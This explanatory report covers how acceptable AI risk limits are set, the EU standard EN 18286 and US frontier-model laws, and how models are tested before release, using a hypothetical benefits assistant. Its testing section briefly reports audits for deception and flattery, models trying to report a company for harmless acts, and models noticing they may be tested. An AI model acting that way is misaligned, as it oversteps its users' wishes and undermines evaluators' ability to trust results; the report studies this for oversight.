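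Safety engineers prefer to design a hazard out, for instance by having an ordinary calculator work out entitlements instead of the language model. Their second choice is a guard, such as holding back any answer that tells someone she doesn't qualify until a caseworker has read it. Warnings come last because people may not follow them. A notice telling claimants to check the official letter is cheap, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer.

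If the calculator cut the 200 cases to 80, the total would be 82 and the assistant would pass. But the department would also be accepting the two life-threatening cases, because a single limit treats every serious harm alike. It would do better to set a separate, much stricter limit for life-threatening cases. It must then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier developers seldom explain how they add up different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole system.

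Medical device manufacturers have followed much the same steps for years under the standard ISO 14971. The European draft takes its definition of a risk management file, the provider's records of this work, from that standard. ISO 14971 also lets manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable. However, it includes a separate step for comparing the device's medical benefits with any risk the manufacturer can't reduce further. The European draft has no separate clause for this.

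Weighing risks against benefits is easier to defend in medicine, where the patient who takes the risk usually stands to benefit too. A claimant who wrongly loses her housing support gains nothing from the quick answers other people received. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, Prinzie asked other standards experts about a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a course. Prinzie argued that benefits typically can't compensate for infringing a fundamental right, and that experts have many methods for setting acceptable risks to health and safety but lack them for rights. The draft has an annex on this problem. It also treats interference with a right as harm even if the person loses nothing and never finds out, which makes such harm hard to count.

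### Three ways to set the limit

An absolute number is the easiest kind of limit to check. The American aviation regulator sets one for all manufacturers. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The same limit per conversation would allow the benefits assistant one seriously harmful answer in 100 years.

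Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose something similar for AI. They found that no major AI framework, including the EU AI Act, puts a number on acceptable risk. They want a public authority to first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. Engineers would then estimate statistically whether the system stays below it. This would separate the value judgement from the measurement, and a supplier with a bad result couldn't argue for a looser limit afterwards. Their own statistical tool is narrower than the proposal. It checks whether small random changes to an input make a system fail, so it would not detect that the assistant has the wrong benefit rates.

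A numerical limit also needs a carefully chosen unit. If a million claimants each have ten conversations a year, a limit of one seriously harmful answer in 100,000 conversations gives each claimant about a one in 10,000 chance of receiving one every year. An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in one group. Language models tend to be less safe and less capable in languages with little training data. Suppose 2% of the assistant's conversations are in such languages, but they produce half of the 100 harmful answers the limit allows each year. Those claimants would face a rate of one in 4,000 conversations, 25 times the limit, even though the assistant as a whole complied with it.

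An absolute number also gives a supplier who meets it no reason to improve further, even if improvement is cheap. The principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) deals with this. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk where reasonably practicable.

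Suppose caseworkers could prevent 60 of the assistant's 100 harmful answers by reviewing every refusal, at a cost of €600,000 a year, or €10,000 for each harmful answer prevented. Under ALARP, the department must consider this cost, but the principle doesn't determine whether it is reasonable. A supplier who would have to pay for the review also has a motive to exaggerate its cost.

European lawmakers disagreed about whether providers should be allowed to consider cost when reducing risk. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required them to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks through design and development as far as "technically feasible",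 and to leave only risk they judge acceptable.

A department could instead require the assistant to be no worse than whatever it replaces. European transport regulation has a version of this rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". The rule is easy to explain to the public, and it guards against rejecting a useful system for faults that are more common in the existing service. If telephone staff give a seriously harmful answer in one call in 20,000, an assistant with a rate of one in 25,000 is an improvement. It would still fail the absolute limit, because it would give 400 harmful answers a year and the limit allows 100.

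The result depends heavily on the baseline, and an understaffed telephone line is an easy baseline to beat. Frontier developers often use a related idea called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. They have compared their models with human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. When the baseline is another model, risk can build up unnoticed. If a developer let each model be 10% riskier than the last, the risk would more than double in eight releases.

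The three approaches work better together, as the British nuclear rules show for two of them. The department could set a ceiling of 100 seriously harmful answers a year, require the assistant to do at least as well as its staff on the same questions, and keep reducing the number of such answers where the cost is reasonable.

### Why frontier developers use capability thresholds

Frontier developers have mostly not set limits of these kinds. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published safety frameworks. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most of the thresholds they have published describe model capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity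 if it can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

Developers have a practical reason for this. They can test what a model can do before release, but the probability of harm also depends on who uses it and how well their targets are defended. The most severe harms have little or no history from which to estimate a rate. The benefits department has an easier task because its assistant has one main purpose and the department can count the assistant's mistakes.

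But a capability is only a proxy for risk. As Ziosi and colleagues note, it leaves out circumstances such as the number of attackers and reveals little about harms such as discrimination. Vague wording also makes the thresholds harder to apply. For example, one framework's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework did not define severe harm, and recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

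In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds for all developers. They estimate the expected harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. Restricting access to vetted users lowers the estimate, while open release raises it because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

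Anterola and colleagues compare the result with $1 billion of damage, which California and New York use in defining catastrophic risk. On their central assumptions, a developer could stay below that threshold only by cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted public access. That implies unrestricted access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. This estimate is very uncertain because they chose most of the inputs themselves as illustrations. They also compare a yearly total with a legal threshold for a single incident.

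Their lowest proposed cyber threshold doesn't depend on that calculation. A model would cross it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget, often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. They also found that no existing body could enforce a shared minimum. California's law, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, however weak that framework is.

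### Who decides what is acceptable

Engineers can estimate that a design will produce 100 seriously harmful answers a year, but they cannot measure whether 100 is too many. The European draft defines acceptable risk as risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", but leaves the provider to set the criteria. It describes consulting affected people, or representatives such as advocacy groups, as useful for setting them. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that neither the AI Act nor its supporting standards are likely to settle the political questions that the Act's requirements raise.

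*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment on what the public wants from AI regulation. It involved 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied at random, comparing how often people chose proposals with different features shows how each feature affected their choices.

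Safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other two features. Proposals aimed at safety therefore won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. These figures understate the preference for safety because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time, which is a clear preference but still leaves about 40% of choices for innovation.

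The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China the result pointed towards safety but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If people had no preference, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The supplementary material also describes the Indian result as just short of significance. Both results became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights, which correct for under-represented groups. The weights matter especially in India, where few people with little education took part and some of their answers counted more than 17 times as much as average. Over half of the Indian respondents also failed a demanding attention check, although excluding everyone who failed it changed the results little across all seven countries.

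People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Experts who write standards and run AI companies are likely to belong to that group, so they may accept more risk than the public would. The experiment didn't measure how many harmful answers people would accept in return for a faster service, so the benefits department would have to ask claimants that question to set a limit.

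### Harms that nobody has listed

A serious objection to this procedure is that nobody can list harms they have not yet imagined. Ziosi and colleagues warn that ready-made lists of AI risks can look more complete than they are, and that incident databases favour events that attracted public attention. Some harms also build up too slowly to show in any single answer, yet developers test many safeguards only on short exchanges. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given harmful advice over months of separate chats.

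Working backwards from outcomes helps a little, because a team that can't foresee every cause of an eviction can still put eviction on its list and look for signs of it. To find harms that aren't on the list, a provider can release the system in stages. If the department opened the assistant to 1% of its usual traffic, it would have about 8,300 conversations in the first month. An unforeseen mistake that affected one conversation in 500 would occur about 17 times, enough for an attentive team to notice. A harm that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would probably not occur at all in that month, so its absence from the trial is not evidence that the assistant meets its limit.

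A safety margin allows for estimates that turn out to be too low. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, partly because tests can miss some of what a model can do, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. The department might aim for at most 50 seriously harmful answers a year to stay below 100. This margin protects claimants if the department has underestimated a harm on its list, but protects them much less from a harm that nobody is counting.

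Monitoring after release can reveal new harms to add to the list, and the European draft requires providers to collect and review information from the system's use and act on it. A claimant who never applied because of a wrong answer may not know she has grounds to complain, so the department would have to look for such cases itself.

Staged release and monitoring work best when the provider can notice harm early and undo it. The department can withdraw the assistant within a day and pay claimants what they missed, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. Where harm would be irreversible, the objection still mostly holds and is a reason to demand a wider safety margin before release.

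## Writing a standard and giving it legal force

A limit of 100 seriously harmful answers a year has little force while it exists only in the benefits department's files. The supplier may never have agreed to it, and a claimant can't rely on it in court. European law gives certain standards much more force. One standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has now been through the whole process.

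The Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as designing and testing the AI system, managing its data, handling incidents and assigning accountability. If the assistant's supplier wants to replace the underlying model, for example, its procedures should establish who tests the new version and who can stop the release. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a quality management framework for any sector.

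(The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules might not count, so suppose that caseworkers also use its assessments when they decide claims.)

### From the Commission's request to a published text

The European Commission requests harmonised standards from recognised standards bodies rather than writing them itself. In May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC for a set on high-risk systems. The Commission lists ten areas for the set to cover: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

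The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that the two bodies had set up in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and don't write the text.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The European Commission later reported this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

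Once a committee has a full draft, the standards bodies open it to public enquiry, when anyone can comment. The draft of EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to reach this stage, on 30 October 2025 according to Longterm Wiki. The committee then normally revises the draft in response, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.

Two weeks before that enquiry opened, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had agreed to shorten this route for late AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote, and would deal with the comments in the next version.

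The last of these measures has a drawback. Suppose a claimants' group points out during an enquiry that a draft's accuracy test uses questions in only one language. The committee could publish the test unchanged and correct it in a later edition, and until then providers who followed the first edition would get its legal benefits. The Commission could still refuse to give the standard legal effect, but that would cause the delay the shortcut was meant to avoid.

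EN 18286 appears to have gone through a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication later that month. The Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026. The whole process took nearly three and a half years.

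### What the citation changes for a provider

Before 14 October, following EN 18286 was only good practice. The citation brings the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. If the assistant's supplier followed the cited standard, an inspector who doubts that it manages its work properly has to show that its procedures don't satisfy the Act. The supplier would have to show that they do if it had written them from scratch. The standard remains voluntary, but a supplier that doesn't follow it would take on more legal risk and probably more paperwork.

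The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to particular requirements in the Act, and EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management. Following EN 18286 therefore does not help the supplier show that the assistant is accurate, that its training data were suitable or that caseworkers can oversee it properly, because other articles cover those matters.

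Even for Article 17, the legal position is less clear than the publicity suggests. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system itself, so Article 17 falls outside it. The European Parliament's researchers describe the presumption more broadly, as covering "the corresponding requirements and obligations", and CEN-CENELEC promote EN 18286 as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17. A buyer whose supplier advertises a system as "presumed compliant" should ask which articles the claim covers and check the answer against the Commission's decision and the annex.

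For most of the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, so its claim to have followed EN 18286 may have had no outside check.

### Nine areas without a standard, and later deadlines

In October 2026 the standards for the other nine areas were still in development. They include the standards on accuracy, robustness, datasets and risk management, which most directly affect whether a claimant gets a correct answer.

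Providers were due to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2026 with hardly any standards to help them, so lawmakers moved the date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists late standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. Parliament had approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

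The deadline for systems in the listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and benefits, is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. The deadline for AI inside certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft entering its enquiry in autumn 2026 would gain legal effect in autumn 2027, weeks before the first deadline. Skipping the formal vote would save some months. Providers can prepare from the drafts in the meantime, but the committee may later change the requirements they have built to.

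By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She criticises the amendment's changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone the requirements. Someone who thinks the Act's demands are about right could also object to the delay, since the claimants will keep using the assistant during those 16 months. If it gives 100 seriously harmful answers a year, they will receive about 133 before its supplier has to meet the high-risk requirements.

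### Who sits on the committee

A standard with legal force is almost a law, but most of the people who draft it are unelected and unnamed. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. For instance, whether an AI assistant may be less accurate in a minority language is a question about discrimination as well as technical tolerances.

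Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24), while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, together about two-thirds as many as all of civil society.

The Commission answered with a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be roughly right, because self-employed consultants might describe themselves as independent and company staff may have been less likely to fill in the form. Outsiders have no good way to find out, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body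 appointed each expert, and the Commission holds no official statistics on their employers.

The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It pointed out that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of every kind, and gives the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000.

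That is a reasonable answer to the charge that industry has shut everyone else out, but it is less convincing about who has influence. Drafting takes years, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while the Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part remain difficult for groups like ANEC. The need for expertise also doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who employs the experts.

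### How open the process is

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to make public the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. But under the committee's code of conduct, participants are asked not to reveal who else took part or whom they represent, unless the official minutes include that information or the person agrees.

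The dispute was partly about how much responsibility the Commission has for the work of private standards bodies. The European Commission (2025) had told the campaigners in a written reply that January that it was "not responsible for the content they produce", though it could decide whether to endorse the finished standards. The Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice expected the Commission to monitor the drafting of standards in detail. The Commission accepted that duty in its reply of February 2026 and added that seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work. But it maintained that it has no power over a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

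In 2024 the Court ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this ruling doesn't cover the minutes and drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the standards.

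The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness, and suggested how.

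The Commission's legal argument may well be correct, but it leaves the public with a right to read the rules only after the committee has settled them. The main remedy is the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a complete draft. The 2025 shortcut is therefore more troubling, because it lets the standards bodies put off dealing with those comments until the next version.

The Commission proposed in October 2026 to replace the EU's general law on standards. The reform would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Setting standards faster won't necessarily make the process more open, as JTC 21's small drafting group showed.

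### A well-run company with a harmful product

Several AI companies, including Anthropic, hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Critics of the standard often point out that a well-run supplier can still sell a bad product.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17 and decided that it could not. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its own objectives. Under the AI Act, the risk is to people's health, safety and rights. A supplier working only from the first idea might record a lawsuit as a risk, and a claimant's lost housing support as a risk only because it could lead to a lawsuit. (ISO/IEC 42001 does also require organisations to assess the effects of their AI on individuals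 and society, so the contrast isn't absolute.)

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fit the Act's aims, so it should direct a supplier's attention to the right harms, but it is still a standard about the supplier. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing draft standards, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet a literal reading of that criterion. This isn't the committee's fault, because Article 17 itself places a duty on the organisation. As a result, the only AI Act standard with legal effect so far can't establish whether the assistant's answers are correct.

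Defenders of EN 18286 can reply that it was never meant to work alone. From December 2027, a supplier with excellent procedures and a harmful assistant will still be breaking the Act's separate requirements on accuracy and risk. But to prove a breach, an inspector will need to know what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is for benefits advice. No harmonised standard will help with that until the companion standards arrive, and under the risk management draft, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. For now, a department that buys an assistant should ask for test results on its own claimants' questions as well as a certificate.

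### Rules for frontier models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as the one behind the benefits assistant, separately from high-risk systems. Duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice that independent experts drafted with industry and civil society. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

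The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, and sets rules for how they organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these rules in detail. A developer has to assign four responsibilities: owning each risk, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, providing assurance that the arrangements work, and overseeing the whole from the top. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The work is divided so that a manager who wants to release a model on time is not the only person judging whether it is safe.

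Signing the code is voluntary. When it opened for signature in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

American states have taken the safety frameworks that developers were already publishing and attached legal duties to them:

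| Rules | Who is covered | Duty concerning frameworks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Companies that choose to publish one | Whatever the company promises | None without a law or contract |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Write a framework, follow it and assign responsibility for risks | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it | Since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
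| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it | From January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |

Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards, how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

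The duty to give reasons matters because developers have kept considerable freedom to change their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 doesn't forbid such a clause, and it lets developers set their own level of safety. But it makes it harder for them to abandon a commitment quietly, and the state's attorney general can take them to court for breaking a current one. The EU code specifies more of what a framework must contain, but only for developers that sign it.

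### Standards backed by law and standards led by industry

The United States has mostly relied on voluntary standards at the national level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 after long consultation with companies and researchers. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations can adopt as much of it as they find useful, and it has no pass mark.

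China's approach is much closer to law. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed safety requirements for public chatbots and other generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider should test its model on at least 1,000 questions and obtain acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The requirements are formally voluntary, but regulators use them when deciding whether a service may open to the public. A standard can therefore set numerical limits on what a product does, although EN 18286 does not. However, the Chinese tests cover political content that the government forbids as well as discrimination and privacy.

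The best argument for giving standards legal force is that some people can't choose which AI system they deal with. A benefits claimant can't switch to another department if its assistant is unreliable. Competition between suppliers may not protect her either, because a supplier that skips expensive tests can offer the department a lower price. A legal duty applies to all suppliers and gives inspectors the power to check them. The presumption of conformity then gives companies a practical reason to follow a common method, which makes their results easier to compare.

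Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that they are available sooner. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, almost three years before EN 18286 had legal effect, and buyers could have required it at any time since. Anthropic published the first developer safety framework in September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Companies also know their own systems best, and they can revise a framework within weeks of discovering a new risk. Legal backing can do harm if the method is poor. A provider that follows an outdated accuracy test keeps the presumption of conformity until the committee revises the standard or the Commission withdraws the citation, and neither is likely to happen quickly.

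The choice between a legal limit and a framework written by the developer should depend heavily on how well the harm can be measured. The case for a legally backed limit on the benefits assistant is strong because testers already know how to count wrong answers about housing support, and the people affected can't opt out. For the most severe risks from frontier models, experts still disagree about what to measure. Fixing one method in law now could entrench a bad one, so it is more sensible to require developers to publish their methods and keep their promises. This justifies starting with frameworks, but not letting developers set the minimum indefinitely.

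The department doesn't have to wait for the law in either case. It can write the limit of 100 seriously harmful answers into its contract with the supplier, along with the test for meeting it and a right to withdraw the assistant. The contract would make even a voluntary standard binding on the supplier. It would protect claimants only if the department were willing to enforce it, which may be difficult once caseworkers depend on the assistant.

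## Testing for harmful behaviour before release

The benefits department wants at most one seriously harmful answer in 100,000 conversations. Before launch it has no real conversations to count, so it must create test conversations and measure how often the assistant fails. Developers of frontier models do this on a much larger scale. When they release a model, they publish the results and its known risks in documents called system cards. A fairly small test can expose a bad system, but showing that failures are rare enough to meet the department's limit takes a very large test.

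### From a requirement to a graded transcript

"Seriously harmful" is too vague to test. Testers need a description that two people reading the same conversation would apply the same way. For housing support, they might count an answer as seriously harmful if following it would cost a claimant at least a month's payment. That includes wrongly telling her that she doesn't qualify, and explaining the rules correctly but leaving out the deadline. Testers also have to decide how to classify borderline cases, such as an answer that gives the wrong amount but tells her to apply anyway.

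To check the description, two caseworkers can grade the same sample separately. Their overall rate of agreement is a poor guide when failures are rare. If each flags a different 2% of the answers, they agree on 96% of the sample even though they never agree that an answer is a failure. The department should look at the answers that at least one caseworker flagged, and rewrite the description until both flag mostly the same ones.

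The next step is to write scenarios, each with a claimant's circumstances, her question and the correct answer. Caseworkers can write the first few hundred from real enquiries to the telephone line. An ordinary program that applies the entitlement rules can then create thousands of variations by changing the rent, savings or household size and calculating the new correct answer. A language model can reword the questions, adding spelling mistakes and leaving out facts. For longer conversations, another model can play a claimant who mentions her savings only if asked, because the assistant can get entitlement wrong by failing to ask.

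Testers should run the scenarios on the complete assistant, including the department's instructions to the model and any calculator it uses, because the same model can behave differently with different safeguards or instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company releases under two names, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from the company's chat website than without them. A supplier's results for the model alone are therefore weak evidence about the assistant, and the department needs to repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

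Each scenario also needs many runs, because language models normally choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. If a scenario causes a failure in one run out of 50, a single run has a 2% chance of revealing the problem, and a hundred runs have an 87% chance.

Every run produces a full transcript of the conversation, which a caseworker or another model grades against the description. The department should then compare its limit with the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results, because a small test can produce no failures by luck.

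### One automated tool and one benchmark

Testers can automate much of this work with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It runs on Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The tester writes a short "seed instruction" describing what to test, such as whether the assistant will admit an earlier mistake when a claimant asks about it. An auditor model fills in the details, plays the claimant and fakes the output of any software the assistant tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery.

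In the first trial of the testing tool Petri, Anthropic tested 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions. Some models tried to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. Few people would have listed this as a hazard in advance, and finding such unexpected behaviour is the main reason to use a tool like Petri.

Anthropic runs a similar audit of its own before release. Its audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 included 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card. A companion page, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, puts the model's average for misaligned behaviour at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Such an average can hide serious failures, because it could mean that 40% of transcripts scored 2 and the rest 1, or that about 4% scored 10 and the rest 1. Buyers should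 ask what share of transcripts reached a serious score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic does report some results in that form.

Automated audits can also give conflicting results. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Petri and Anthropic's other tests gave different results for how often Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned that it might be in a test, and that Anthropic seemed confident Petri was wrong.

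A benchmark is less flexible than Petri, but every system gets the same questions and grading, so their results can be compared. AILuminate, a standard benchmark for chatbot safety from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including suicide and self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice on matters such as health and law. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the other half secret for official tests, so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

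A set of evaluator models checks whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules. A system is graded "Good" if it produces roughly as many bad replies as a pair of reference models, "Very Good" if it produces fewer than half as many, and "Excellent" if fewer than one in 1,000 of its replies is bad. In the first official results, in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "Very Good", GPT-4o was "Good" and no system was "Excellent".

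Those models are now long out of date. Developers' own tests of the same kind are more informative about recent models, and they show how a single overall grade can hide differences between topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but requests about tracking and surveillance worse.

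Even an "Excellent" grade would permit a failure rate 100 times the department's limit. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because AILuminate's prompts are designed to provoke bad replies and most claimants' questions aren't. But AILuminate has too few prompts to confirm a failure rate as low as one in 100,000.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is *p* and the department carries out *n* independent runs. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so the department can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 conversations a year. To show that the rate is below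 one in 100,000, the department needs about 300,000 clean runs.

That test is hard on a good assistant as well as a bad one:

| True failure rate | Failures expected in 300,000 runs | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 74% |

An assistant with half the permitted failure rate would fail the test nearly four times in five. The department could instead use a bigger test that allows some failures. With two million runs, it could accept up to 12 failures and still have 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit. An assistant at half the limit would then pass 79% of the time. The department should fix the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because a supplier who can keep adding runs until the result looks good will eventually pass by chance.

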